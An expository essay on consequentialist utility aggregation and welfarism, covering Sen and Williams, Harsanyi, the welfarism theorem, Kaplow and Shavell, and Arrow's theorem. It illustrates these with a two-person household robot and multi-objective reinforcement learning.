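# Consequentialist utility aggregation: writing the value of a world as a function of individual utilities, and what this means for the goals of agents

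## The claim that a world's value depends on individual well-being

Consequentialist utility aggregation ranks acts by how good the resulting worlds are, and it calculates how good a world is from how well off each individual in it is. Utilitarians, who hold the best-known version, add up everyone's well-being and count the world with the larger total as better. Welfare economists compare policies in much the same way, and some computer scientists now use such totals as objectives for programs that serve several people at once. This practice assumes that a world's value depends on individual well-being. That assumption has weaker and stronger versions, and an argument for a weaker version may not support a stronger one.

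Suppose a household robot that serves two people, Ann and Bob, has two possible plans. One leads to the world (10, 0) and the other to (4, 4), where the first number is Ann's utility and the second is Bob's. A person's utility is how good the world is for that person. Ranking the worlds by the sum of utilities puts (10, 0) first, by 10 to 8. Ranking them by the minimum, which is the utility of the worse-off person, puts (4, 4) first, by 4 to 0. The geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their utilities, also puts (4, 4) first.

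Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use these numbers to show how a policy that maximises a sum can leave one person with nothing. Giving people different weights does not solve the problem. If Bob's utility counts double, (4, 4) beats (10, 0) by 12 to 10, but (0, 10) would beat both with 20 and leave Ann with nothing. Fan and colleagues imagine the same problem at a delivery company, where engineers raise the weight on badly served districts and find that the program now neglects others.

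The three rules belong to one family, the generalised means, with the formula ((u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p). The formula gives the average at p = 1, which ranks worlds exactly as the sum does when the number of people is fixed. It approaches the geometric mean as p falls towards 0, and the minimum as p falls without limit. Ann and Bob's two worlds are tied at about p = 0.76, and (4, 4) ranks higher for any smaller p. A fairly mild departure from the sum is therefore enough to prefer (4, 4), but the right value of p can't be determined by arithmetic.

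### The three parts of utilitarianism

The economist Amartya Sen did most to separate utilitarianism into its component claims. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, Sen (1979) set out to criticise utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism. In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams (1982) then divided utilitarianism into the three parts that most later writers use: consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to the worlds they lead to; welfarism, the view that the value of a world depends only on individual utilities; and sum-ranking, the rule that of two worlds, the one with the larger total utility is better.

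Sen and Williams see each part as discarding information. If the robot reached (10, 0) by breaking a promise to Bob, welfarism discards the promise, except for its effects on anyone's utility, and keeps the pair (10, 0). Sum-ranking keeps only the total, 10, so we can no longer tell whether Ann had all 10, Bob had all 10, or each had 5. Consequentialism extends this loss from judging worlds to judging acts and rules. On this accounting, individual people matter about as much as individual petrol tanks do in a study of national fuel consumption.

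One can accept some parts of utilitarianism and reject others. A rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person is consequentialist and welfarist but doesn't sum utilities; economists often read John Rawls's difference principle this way. Someone who thinks a broken promise makes a world worse, apart from any harm to well-being, rejects welfarism but may still be a consequentialist. Someone who would keep the promise even if that made the world worse rejects consequentialism, but may agree with a utilitarian about which world is worse.

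Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, divides the textbook doctrine a little differently, listing hedonism, the theory that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, as a separate component. This makes little difference to aggregation, since one can add up well-being whatever it consists in. Sen and Williams make the more important point that, as a guide to public policy, utilitarianism presupposes some agency that chooses states of affairs for a whole society, and a political state can exist without one. A robot with a single objective is such an agency by construction, though on a very small scale.

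### How the sum came in

The claim that a world's value depends on individual utilities doesn't by itself justify adding them, and for a long time utilitarians offered little argument for doing so. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, trace the doctrine to Leibniz, credit Jeremy Bentham with making it widely known, and judge that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all took the summing for granted.

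In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham calls the community a "fictitious body" and defines its interest as "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it." The fourth chapter gives a procedure for applying this definition to an act. For each person the act affects, we put a value on every pleasure and pain it causes, including later ones that follow from the earlier, and work out the balance. We then add up the good balances, add up the bad ones, and subtract. Bentham thought a proof of the principle of utility was both impossible and unnecessary, because a chain of proofs has to begin somewhere. Even if he is right about this, he gives no defence of summing in particular, as Greaves remarks.

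In *Utilitarianism*, Mill offers what looks more like an argument. He says that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to the aggregate of all persons. But this leaves open how to combine different people's happiness. Someone who values a world by its lowest individual utility can also accept that Ann's happiness is good for Ann and Bob's is good for Bob. In a footnote replying to Herbert Spencer, Mill adds that a given quantity of happiness is worth the same whether one person has all of it or several people share it. This does imply the sum, because moving 5 units from Ann to Bob would then leave the world's value unchanged, so only the total could matter. But Mill calls this claim "the very principle itself" rather than a premise supporting the principle of utility, so it gives someone who doubts the sum no independent reason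 to accept it.

Sidgwick came closest to giving a reason for summing utilities. In *Methods of Ethics*, he treats a person's good on the whole as a quantity made up of the goods of successive moments, none of which gets more or less weight because of its date. He then builds universal good from the goods of all individuals in the same way, and finds it self-evident that no individual's good is of more importance than any other's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". This impartiality does not single out the sum, because the minimum and the geometric mean also do not depend on who has which utility. His companion maxim is stronger: one ought not to prefer one's own lesser good to the greater good of another. If every larger gain outweighs every smaller loss, whoever bears them, ranking by the total follows. Sidgwick openly held that utilitarianism requires this axiom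 of benevolence as its rational basis, so it is somewhat unfair to say that he took the sum for granted, but he did not derive the axiom from anything that a defender of the minimum already believes.

According to Sidgwick, the "first and most fundamental assumption" behind a total is that pleasures and pains are commensurable: each has a definite quantity, pains are negative, and a neutral zero lies between them. Without this assumption, maximising their sum would be a mathematical absurdity. Sidgwick also noticed that expositions of utilitarianism often ignored distribution. When two totals were equal, he would choose the more equal distribution, and he expected apparent ties to be common because all such estimates are rough. For Ann and Bob, this ranks (5, 5) above (10, 0), but (4, 4) still ranks below (10, 0) because its total is lower.

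In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi used axioms about choice under risk to derive the claim that a world's value is a sum of individual utilities, and this is the argument that later writers take most seriously.

### Five claims, each stronger than the last

Let x and y be worlds with the same n people. The utilitarian view of value contains five claims, and each implies all those before it.

1. Worlds have a value. Some number W(x) represents how good each world is, so that x is at least as good as y exactly when W(x) ≥ W(y).
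2. The value is a function of individual utilities, which is welfarism: W(x) = F(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)).
3. The function is separable. Let a and b be two possible sets of utilities for the people whom a choice affects, and c and d two possible sets for everyone else. Then F(a, c) ≥ F(b, c) exactly when F(a, d) ≥ F(b, d). The levels of unaffected people make no difference to the ranking.
4. The function is a plain sum: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.
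5. The sum also runs over time: W = Σₜ Σᵢ uᵢₜ, where uᵢₜ is the well-being of person i at time t.

The opening claim is itself disputed. Sen and Williams note that a rational agent may hold several values that have no common measure, and report that critics such as Stuart Hampshire and Charles Taylor doubt whether the utilitarian's question calls for that kind of answer. Claim 2 places very few restrictions on F, and by itself would allow a rule that ignores Bob. Most welfarists therefore add anonymity, the principle that swapping who has which utility does not change a world's value. Part of the support for claim 2 is a theorem of social choice theory that derives it from Pareto indifference (two options equally good for everyone are equally good overall) and two further conditions.

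Separability rules out measuring a world's value by its minimum utility. If Bob's utility is 0, raising Ann's from 4 to 10 leaves the minimum at 0, but if Bob's is 20, the same change raises the minimum to 10. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, can accept separability and still reject the plain sum. They add up transformed utilities, such as their square roots, so that each further unit of a person's utility adds less than the one before.

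| Rule | Value of (10, 0) | Value of (4, 4) | Strongest claim it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 | 4, or 5 if each person's utility is a sum over moments |
| Sum of square roots | 3.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 4 | 3, while every utility is above zero |
| Minimum | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Claim 5 implies that a life that starts badly and ends well is exactly as good as one that starts well and ends badly, if their moments add up to the same total. Sidgwick's account of a person's good fits this claim. Bentham also sums pleasures, but he holds that a pleasure's nearness in time raises its value to the person who has it, which amounts to giving later moments smaller weights.

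All five claims concern the value of worlds. Consequentialism links that value to action by requiring agents to choose the act that leads to the world with the highest W. When the outcome is uncertain, they should choose the act with the highest expected W, which is the average of W over possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities.

### Three quantities called utility

In these formulas, u stands for utility in the sense of well-being, meaning how good a life is for the person who lives it. Economists often use "utility" to mean preference satisfaction, which can differ from well-being. For example, Ann may want a stranger she met on a train to recover from an illness. If he recovers and she never hears of it, her preference is satisfied, but her life may be no better for it. A preference ordering alone also doesn't measure how strongly Ann prefers one world to another, so utilities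 of 2 and 1 represent her preference as well as 100 and 1 do.

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility derives quantities from choices under risk. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, with strawberries in between. If a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0, the utility of a strawberry is the probability at which she is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with that probability and a coconut otherwise. If Ann's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, she prefers whatever has higher utility, and the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. If strawberries have utility 0.8 and apples 0.4, an even chance of one or the other has utility 0.6. The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints is arbitrary, and any scale of the form a·u + b, with a above zero, represents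 her preferences equally well. Ann's and Bob's preferences alone therefore don't give their utilities a common unit.

Ann's utility of 0.8 for a strawberry reflects how she gambles. In terms of well-being, a strawberry may be only halfway between a coconut and a banana for her, and its utility may be higher because she is cautious. If Bob is just like her, their well-being adds up to 1 both in a world where each gets a strawberry and in a world where Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut. Their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, however, add up to 1.6 in the first world and 1 in the second. So "maximise the sum of utilities" can mean two different things, at least if well-being has a scale of its own. Greaves tentatively argues that before decision theory, the word "well-being" did not pick out any one numerical scale.

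### What a reinforcement learner maximises

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. At each time step it is in some state. For the household robot, the state might consist of its position, its battery level and who is waiting for what. In each state the program can take certain actions, such as bringing Ann her lunch or cleaning Bob's room. The action and chance together determine the next state, and the program receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that specifies which action the learner takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. Some policies depend only on the current state, and others also depend on what happened earlier.

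The learner's goal is to maximize the return, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, not just the next reward. Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, three rewards of 10 followed by nothing give a return of 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the learner usually seeks the policy with the highest expected return. Many learners look for this policy by estimating the expected return from taking each action in each state, and correcting the estimates as rewards arrive. Sidgwick would have objected to discounting later rewards, except to account for uncertainty about the future.

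When a learner serves two people, Ann and Bob, Fan and colleagues give it a separate reward for each person at every step. A run then ends with two returns, G(Ann) and G(Bob), which they treat as the two people's utilities. A function W combines these into one number, and the learner's goal is to maximize the average of that number. If W is the sum, the designer can add Ann's and Bob's rewards at each step and train an ordinary learner on the result, because the discounted total is the same. If W is the minimum or the geometric mean, the value of helping Bob depends on how much he and Ann have already received, which a reward based only on the current state and action generally won't capture.

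## Whether well-being is the only thing that counts

A designer who combines Ann's and Bob's returns into one number ignores everything else about what the robot did. This is harmless only if welfarism (claim 2 in the list above) is true, meaning that nothing except people's well-being makes a world better or worse. Apparent exceptions include a broken promise, an undeserved fortune, and a ruined landscape where nobody lives. Welfarists respond with a theorem showing that anyone who counts such things for their own sake must give up at least one of three premises, each of which looks modest by itself.

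### The welfarism theorem

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, prove the theorem in an unusually general form. They assume a fixed population and at least three alternatives. Each alternative is like an empty slot for a world, and a profile describes what fills every slot. For each slot, the profile lists everyone's utility and any other facts that someone might think important, such as whether the press is free or who works hard. A method of evaluation takes a profile and ranks the slots, with ties allowed. The theorem's premises are conditions on this method.

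1. Unlimited domain: the method gives a ranking for every logically possible profile, however unlikely.
2. Pareto indifference: if everyone is equally well off in x and in y, then x and y are equally good.
3. Binary independence of irrelevant alternatives: how x ranks against y depends only on the utilities and other facts in x and y, and not on what any third alternative contains.

The conclusion is that one ordering of utility lists ranks the alternatives in every profile, so the other facts never make a difference. This is surprising, because independence expressly allows them to count. (It is also weaker than the independence condition in Arrow's impossibility theorem, which lets the ranking depend only on who prefers what.)

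The proof is short when there are four alternatives. Let u be the utilities (10, 0) and v the utilities (4, 4). Let k stand for the fact that the robot broke a promise to Bob in reaching (10, 0), and k′ for the fact that it never made a promise. Let m and m′ stand for whatever other facts go with (4, 4).

| Profile | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u, k | v, m | anything | anything |
| 2 | u, k | v, m | u, k′ | v, m′ |
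| 3 | u, k′ | v, m′ | u, k′ | v, m′ |
| 4 | u, k′ | v, m′ | anything | anything |

Profile 1 contains the broken promise and profile 4 does not, but x and y have the same utilities in both. To show that x must rank against y in the same way in both, we use profiles 2 and 3, which unlimited domain allows. Profile 2 matches profile 1 in x and y, so by independence x and y rank the same way in both. Within profile 2, everyone is equally well off in x and z, and equally well off in y and w. Pareto indifference therefore makes x as good as z and y as good as w, so x ranks against y just as z ranks against w. Profile 3 matches profile 2 in z and w, so by independence z and w rank the same way in both. By Pareto indifference, x ranks against y in profile 3 just as z ranks against w. By independence, x and y have that same ranking in profile 4, so the broken promise does not affect how they rank.

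With only three alternatives the chain is longer, because z has to stand in for y and then for x. A similar chain shows that it doesn't matter which slots the utilities occupy. We can then define a single ordering of lists in which u is at least as good as v if the method ranks a slot containing u at least as high as a slot containing v. This ordering is transitive because, for any three lists, some profile contains all three, and the method ranks their slots consistently.

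Earlier versions of the theorem held the other facts fixed and let only the utilities vary, so they could not show how a method uses those facts. If Ann works hard in every alternative, a rule that counts her utility twice qualifies as welfarist, even if it does so to reward hard work. Blackorby and colleagues let the other facts vary too. They can then use a weaker form of anonymity, which requires the ranking to stay the same when we swap both Ann's and Bob's utilities and their personal characteristics. Someone who thinks that hard workers deserve more can accept this condition. But if the same characteristics are possible for everyone, the condition and the three premises together still imply that (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good, no matter who works harder.

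The proof needs unlimited domain, as a case in the same paper shows. The case has four alternatives and only two possible sets of other facts. In one set, the first person is fat in two of the alternatives and thin in the other two, and the second set reverses this. The method adds up utilities under one set of facts, and under the other it counts the worse-off person's utility three times. Applied to Ann and Bob, it puts (10, 0) ahead of (4, 4) by 10 to 8 under one set and behind by 10 to 16 under the other. The method satisfies Pareto indifference. It also satisfies independence, because no alternative has the same facts in both sets, so independence doesn't constrain how the two rankings relate. But no single ordering of utilities produces both rankings. Some profiles may be unrealistic, since a severe disability may limit how well a life can go, but Blackorby and colleagues reply that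 profiles are there to test a method's principles, and that an unlikely profile can do this as well as a likely one.

If we consider just one profile, Pareto indifference is enough by itself to make a ranking of worlds welfarist, but it may not restrict the ranking at all. If no two of the available worlds give everyone exactly the same utilities, Pareto indifference never applies. Even a method that ranks worlds entirely by how many promises people keep then counts as welfarist, because some ordering of utility lists matches it.

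Someone with other values seems to have little reason to reject independence in this form, since it applies only when both the utilities and the other facts are the same. Most of the dispute is therefore about Pareto indifference. Blackorby and colleagues defend it with Robert Goodin's idea that if one world is better than another, it must be better for at least one person. Otherwise we might recommend changes that help nobody and may harm everyone.

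### From an ordering to a number

The theorem gives an ordering of utility lists, but an agent that maximises W needs a number for each list. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, show that two further conditions are enough to represent the ordering by numbers. Under weak Pareto, a world is better if everyone is better off in it. Under continuity, small changes in utilities don't cause jumps in the ranking, so if every world in a sequence is at least as good as some world y, the world that the sequence approaches is too.

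Given both conditions, every utility list has exactly one equivalent level, meaning a utility that would make the world equally good if everyone had it. If we start with everyone at the lowest utility in the list and raise them all together to the highest, continuity guarantees that some level along the way is as good as the list, and weak Pareto guarantees that only one is. We can use that level as the value of W. For (10, 0) it is 5 if we rank by the sum, 2.5 if we rank by the sum of square roots, and 0 if we rank by the minimum. For (4, 4) it is 4 whichever ranking we use.

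Leximin, the rule that ranks worlds by their worst-off person and breaks ties by the next worst-off, satisfies all three premises of the theorem but isn't continuous. It ranks (3.9, 10), (3.99, 10), (3.999, 10) and so on below (4, 6), but ranks their limit, (4, 10), above it. No numerical W can represent leximin if utility can take any real value. For each level a, leximin ranks (a, a + 2) above (a, a + 1), so there would have to be a gap between the values W gives them. The gaps for different levels can't overlap, because raising the worse-off person from a to anything higher outweighs every gain to the better-off person. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that no other gap contains, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions. A numerical W does exist if utility comes only in whole units, but with real-valued utility leximin fails claim 1 even though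 it depends only on utilities.

### Redistribution and torture

In 1979 Sen offered a case meant as a counterexample to Pareto indifference, and *In Defense of Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2002) added numbers to it. In world x, one person is poor and hungry and another is rich and has plenty of food. In world y, some of the rich person's food has gone to the poor person, as might happen through a tax. In world z, no food moves, but the poor person, who is a sadist, tortures the rich one.

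| | x: no change | y: food transfer | z: torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor person | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Rich person | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The transfer raises the total from 140 to 150 and the minimum from 40 to 70, so any welfarist rule that doesn't favour inequality ranks y above x. Pareto indifference implies that z is as good as y, so if redistributing food is an improvement, the torture is too. Sen concluded that we should give up Pareto indifference, and therefore welfarism.

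Blackorby and colleagues reply that our horror at torture rests on beliefs about its effects on well-being, which the example asks us to suspend. Torture victims suffer terribly, often for years afterwards, and it is hard to believe that losing some food could be as bad, or that hurting someone could do a hungry person as much good as a meal. They also point out that no reasonable government would permit one named person to torture another. It would have to change the law more widely, with disastrous effects on how people behave. Ng (1981), in *Welfarism*, had similarly defended welfarism against Sen. He argued that we keep to the prohibition on torture because consistent observance protects people's attitudes and social harmony, and so promotes welfare in the long run, rather than because the prohibition is a basic value.

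These replies explain why we should never act as if we were in Sen's example, but they don't show that welfarism gets the example right, because its numbers already include the victim's later suffering and the effects on everyone's behaviour. Ng (1990) insists in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* that ultimate moral principles must hold in every conceivable circumstance, and that we can't dismiss a counterexample for being hypothetical, so he can hardly object that this case is unrealistic. He has to accept that z is better than x and explain why it seems otherwise. He says that people mistake rules that usually promote welfare for ultimate values. That may well be true of torture, but someone could say the same about almost any moral conviction.

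A better reply is that nobody is better off in y than in z, so ranking y higher benefits no one. If the torture world gave the two people 71 and 81 instead of 70 and 80, someone who still preferred the food transfer would prefer a world that is worse for both people, including the one the preference is meant to protect.

### Lewd and Prude

Sen had already argued in 1970 that unanimous preferences should not always decide the outcome. In his example, two people, Lewd and Prude, could read a single copy of a scandalous novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because the thought amuses him, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. "Utility" here means preference.

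| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | nobody reads |

If people may decide for themselves what to read, then Prude's preference determines whether it is better that he reads the book or that nobody does. He prefers that nobody reads it, so that is better. Likewise, Lewd prefers reading the book to nobody reading it, so it is better that Lewd reads it. But both prefer that Prude reads it rather than Lewd, so by weak Pareto that is better too. These rankings form a cycle, since Prude reading is better than Lewd reading, which is better than nobody reading, which is better than Prude reading. The cycle arises even though each person controls only one comparison, between reading the book himself and nobody reading it.

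A welfarist can answer that these preferences are a poor guide to well-being. Ng notes that people's preferences often reflect concern for others, and argues that such concerns shouldn't enter a social total that already counts those others directly. Suppose Prude's life goes equally well whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does, and worse if Prude reads it, while Lewd's life goes best if Lewd reads it. Then Lewd reading the book is at least as good for each of them as any other outcome, and respecting their liberty doesn't conflict with promoting their well-being.

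This answer doesn't help if Lewd's reading would really make Prude miserable. Blackorby and colleagues consider a version in which the utilities do measure well-being. Two friends disagree about a violent film. In one profile, each friend's well-being depends only on whether she herself goes. Their utilities are (1, 1) if only the first friend goes, (3, 3) if only the second goes, and (3, 1) if neither goes. If each decides for herself, the second friend goes, which is also best for both. In another profile, each friend's well-being depends partly on whether the other goes, and the utilities for the same three outcomes are (2, 3), (1, 2) and (3, 1). If each decides for herself, the second friend going ranks above neither going, which ranks above the first friend going. Yet both are better off if the first friend goes than if the second does.

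Blackorby and colleagues conclude that the right to decide should depend on the profile. The usual justification for such rights is that the choice affects their holder much more than anyone else, and this is true in one profile but not in the other. Making the right depend on the profile removes the contradiction, but it also means that your right to choose your own reading weakens as your neighbours become more upset about it, which is what many liberals wanted to rule out.

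### A small gain for everyone

The legal economists Kaplow and Shavell (2001) generalized the conflict in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. Suppose W assigns a number to every complete description of the world, depends on something besides utilities, and is continuous in some good that everyone wants. Then W ranks some world above another that everyone strictly prefers.

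*Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2000) explains the proof. If fairness has any weight of its own, there must be two worlds, Fair and Unfair, in which everyone has the same utility but W is higher in Fair. For instance, wrongdoers in Fair compensate their victims, while in Unfair they pay higher fines and social insurance compensates the victims. If Unfair also has slightly lower administrative costs, and the saving of perhaps a penny per person is shared equally, then everyone is better off in Unfair. But because W is continuous, it is still higher in Fair if the saving is small enough.

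The conflict can be large, as Sen's example shows. If avoiding torture is worth 20 extra units of utility for each person, then W ranks the food transfer, with utilities 70 and 80, above a torture world with utilities 89 and 99. Someone who thinks torture is that bad will presumably accept this ranking. The theorem assumes the Pareto principle, so it can't show that they are wrong, but it does mean they can't claim that their other values only settle matters on which people's interests conflict.

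The legal scholar Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, agrees that the proof is valid but rejects its assumptions. Without continuity, one can rank worlds by well-being and use fairness only to break ties, which never conflicts with weak Pareto. Kaplow and Shavell object that a billionth of a cent per person would then outweigh any amount of unfairness, and that nobody who takes fairness seriously could want this. But Chang also describes theories in which fairness overrides every welfarist concern unless everyone would agree to waive it. In these theories, a penny for each person can outweigh a great injustice, but a huge gain to Ann can't if Bob objects. So a theory can be discontinuous without treating fairness as trivial.

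Chang's theories also violate independence, as his example of Lewd and Prude shows. Prude has a right not to read the book, so nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But if Lewd is able to read it, he can threaten to do so, and Prude would then rather waive his right and read it himself, so Prude reading it ranks above nobody reading it. The order of two outcomes therefore depends on whether a third is possible. Kaplow and Shavell call this absurd and treat independence as a matter of logical consistency. Chang replies that logic doesn't require independence, and that taking waivable rights seriously gives us a reason to consider what else is possible. He seems right about the logic, but someone who accepts his view can no longer give each world a value that stays the same whatever the alternatives are. An agent that maximises a W of the kind in claim 1 does give each world such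 a value, so its objective satisfies independence.

In 2003, Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang raised a further objection, pointing out that the proof concerns a society with one fixed set of utility functions. In social choice theory, welfarism also requires the same ordering of utilities for every possible set of utility functions. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a method that maximises the sum of utilities in one society and the minimum in another because their traditions differ. In a reply with the same title as their original article, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree but consider this irrelevant to their purpose. Someone who thinks that the punishment should fit the crime wants this to matter within a society, and so isn't indifferent between two legal systems that give everyone the same utility if punishments always fit the crime in one and never do in the other.

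### Unseen beauty and undeserved happiness

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other as ugly as possible. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. The theorem needs a population, so suppose that Ann and Bob each have a utility of 5 in both worlds, and that the beauty or ugliness is on a distant planet that will never affect them. Pareto indifference then implies that the two worlds are equally good. If Moore's preference for beauty trades off continuously against well-being, he should also be willing to give both Ann and Bob some small headache to make the planet beautiful instead of ugly.

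Ng starts from the opposite intuition and tries to derive welfarism from it. He takes it as an axiom that nothing matters morally in a world that never contains conscious beings. He then extends this to worlds whose conscious beings can perceive but can't feel happy or miserable. He argues that if something could matter in our world without affecting anyone's feelings, it could also matter in a world without feelings, since he sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. Because he has already ruled out the latter, he concludes that only effects on feelings matter morally in our world.

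The axiom is plausible, and many readers of Moore's example share Ng's reaction. The last step is much weaker. Some things might matter only where there are beings with feelings, but for reasons other than their effects on those feelings. Desert is an obvious candidate, since nobody can deserve happiness in a world where nobody can be happy. Someone could therefore accept everything Ng says about empty worlds and still think it matters whether the people who are happy in our world deserve to be.

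Suppose Ann is kind and Bob is cruel. Immanuel Kant and W. D. Ross would both say that happiness should go with virtue, so that (8, 2), where Ann has 8 and Bob has 2, is better than (2, 8). An anonymous welfarist has to call them equally good. In one respect this case is harder for welfarists than Moore's, because the value concerns how people fare and most people find it appealing. Welfarists often reply that rewarding good conduct encourages more of it, so giving people what they deserve leads to higher utilities later. Ng adds that our sense of justice may have evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, which doesn't guarantee that it promotes welfare. But he explains the satisfaction we take in knowledge in the same way and counts it as part of our welfare, so an evolutionary origin can't discredit a value by itself. Kaplow and Shavell's result does mean that a believer in desert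 has to accept that W will rank some world in which people get what they deserve above another in which they don't, even though the first is worse for everyone, including the virtuous.

### Counting more things as well-being

Sen also objects to measuring utility by how far people's desires are satisfied, because people who have lived with deprivation for a long time often adjust their desires to what they can get. He wrote in 1987 that the slave and the destitute "may have the courage to desire little". Measured this way, Bob's utility may be high only because he has given up hope, and a rule that favours the worse off will then give him no priority.

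Blackorby and colleagues accept the point as a criticism of actual preferences. They favour accounts of well-being that correct for this problem, such as Wayne Sumner's, on which a person is well off if he is satisfied with his life and his judgement is informed and autonomous. On this account, Bob's resignation doesn't make him well off if he doesn't know what he is missing, or if someone has trained him not to want it. Ng can't use this correction as easily because he equates welfare with happiness, so on his view Bob is well off if he is as happy as he seems.

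Sen's own alternative is to look at what people can do and be. He calls a person's achievements, such as being well nourished, functionings. He calls the opportunities to achieve them capabilities, and he values these opportunities in themselves. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the one who fasts could have eaten more. Other critics of welfarism also care about opportunity, because they hold people responsible for how they use their opportunities. Blackorby and colleagues compare this to parents who try to give their children opportunities, although their concern is how the children's lives go. They also think that welfarism can accommodate Sen's view. This requires only a ranking, for each person, of the possible combinations of functionings and capabilities. The position of the person's combination in that ranking can then serve as their utility.

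James Griffin's account of well-being includes enjoyment and good health, but also liberty, autonomy, understanding, accomplishment and good relationships. On this account, censorship is bad for those who live under it even if they don't mind, so a welfarist doesn't have to claim that liberty matters only because it makes people feel better. Blackorby and colleagues consider a broad account of this kind essential. They say their premises would be much less attractive without it, since Pareto indifference means ignoring whatever the account leaves out.

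Welfarists who disagree about what well-being includes can disagree widely about which worlds are better. Ng imagines two peoples on planets light years apart, one prosperous and the other poor. Neither can help the other or learn anything useful from it. If they learned of each other's existence, the prosperous people would be upset that they couldn't help, and the poor people would be upset by the comparison. Ng would consider this knowledge undesirable even if the overall loss of happiness were slight. But someone who follows Griffin and counts understanding as part of well-being might say that both peoples are better off for knowing. Both welfarists accept the formula W = F(u₁, …, uₙ), but they reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what the individual utilities measure.

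If we put no limits on u, any value W fits the formula, even one that counts only cathedrals. We can define each person's "utility" in a world as W divided by the number of people, and these utilities then sum to W. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, use this freedom deliberately. In their framework the individual numbers may summarise a person's doings and beings, life expectancy or opportunities, so they speak of "evaluation functions" rather than utilities. The theorems still hold, but they don't show that only well-being matters. Chang makes a similar complaint about Kaplow and Shavell. He says that if they stretch the definition of welfarism to cover every theory that respects the Pareto principle, their result reduces to the claim that the Pareto principle implies the Pareto principle.

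Welfarism is therefore a substantive claim only if we can decide how well off people are before deciding which worlds are better. One way to do this is to count only differences that enter a person's experience. Blackorby and colleagues find it attractive to say that someone whose experiences are the same in two worlds is equally well off in both, though their theorem doesn't depend on it. On this view, a broken promise that Bob never learns about, and that never affects his life, does him no harm, so under Pareto indifference we can't count it. This claim is substantive, and many people will reject it. If we say instead that the broken promise makes Bob worse off whether he knows or not, we avoid the counterexample, but we no longer use well-being to explain why promises matter.

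Broadening the account of well-being doesn't resolve the torture case either. Suppose that, besides causing pain, torture lowers the victim's well-being by another 15 because it violates his dignity. Sen can make the torture milder until the victim's utility is 80 again. Anyone who still prefers the food transfer must believe that torture is bad for some reason besides its effect on the victim's well-being.

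It would be strange to say that the beauty of a planet nobody will ever see is good for someone, or that Bob's deserved misery is good for Bob. So a welfarist who accepts everything on Griffin's list still has to deny that the beauty or the misery makes a world better in itself.

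## Comparing utility between persons

Even if only well-being matters, we can't add Ann's utility to Bob's unless a unit of hers is worth as much as a unit of his. Suppose world A gives Ann 4 and Bob 6, and world B gives Ann 6 and Bob 3. The sum ranks A first, by 10 to 9. If we double every number on Ann's scale, her preferences and the relative sizes of her gains stay the same, but the sum now ranks B first, by 15 to 14. The product of the two utilities ranks A first both times, by 24 to 18 and then 48 to 36.

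The product depends instead on where each person's zero lies. If we subtract 3 from Ann's original utilities, the product ranks B first, by 9 to 6, while the sum still ranks A first, by 7 to 6. The minimum depends on both the zero and the unit. It ranks A first on the original scales, by 4 to 3, but B first if we subtract 3 from Ann's utilities or divide them by 4. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility leaves the unit and the zero of each person's scale arbitrary, so none of these rules gives a definite answer if such utilities are all we know about Ann and Bob.

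### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed how little we can do without comparing people. He considered methods that take everyone's preference orderings and produce a ranking for society as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists his five conditions:

1. Universal domain: the method works for every possible combination of preference orderings.
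2. Ordering: the social ranking is complete and transitive.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, then x ranks above y.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how x ranks against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
5. Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.

Arrow proved that no method satisfies all five conditions if there are at least two people and at least three alternatives. Majority voting, for instance, satisfies every condition except ordering. If one person prefers x to y to z, another prefers y to z to x, and a third prefers z to x to y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

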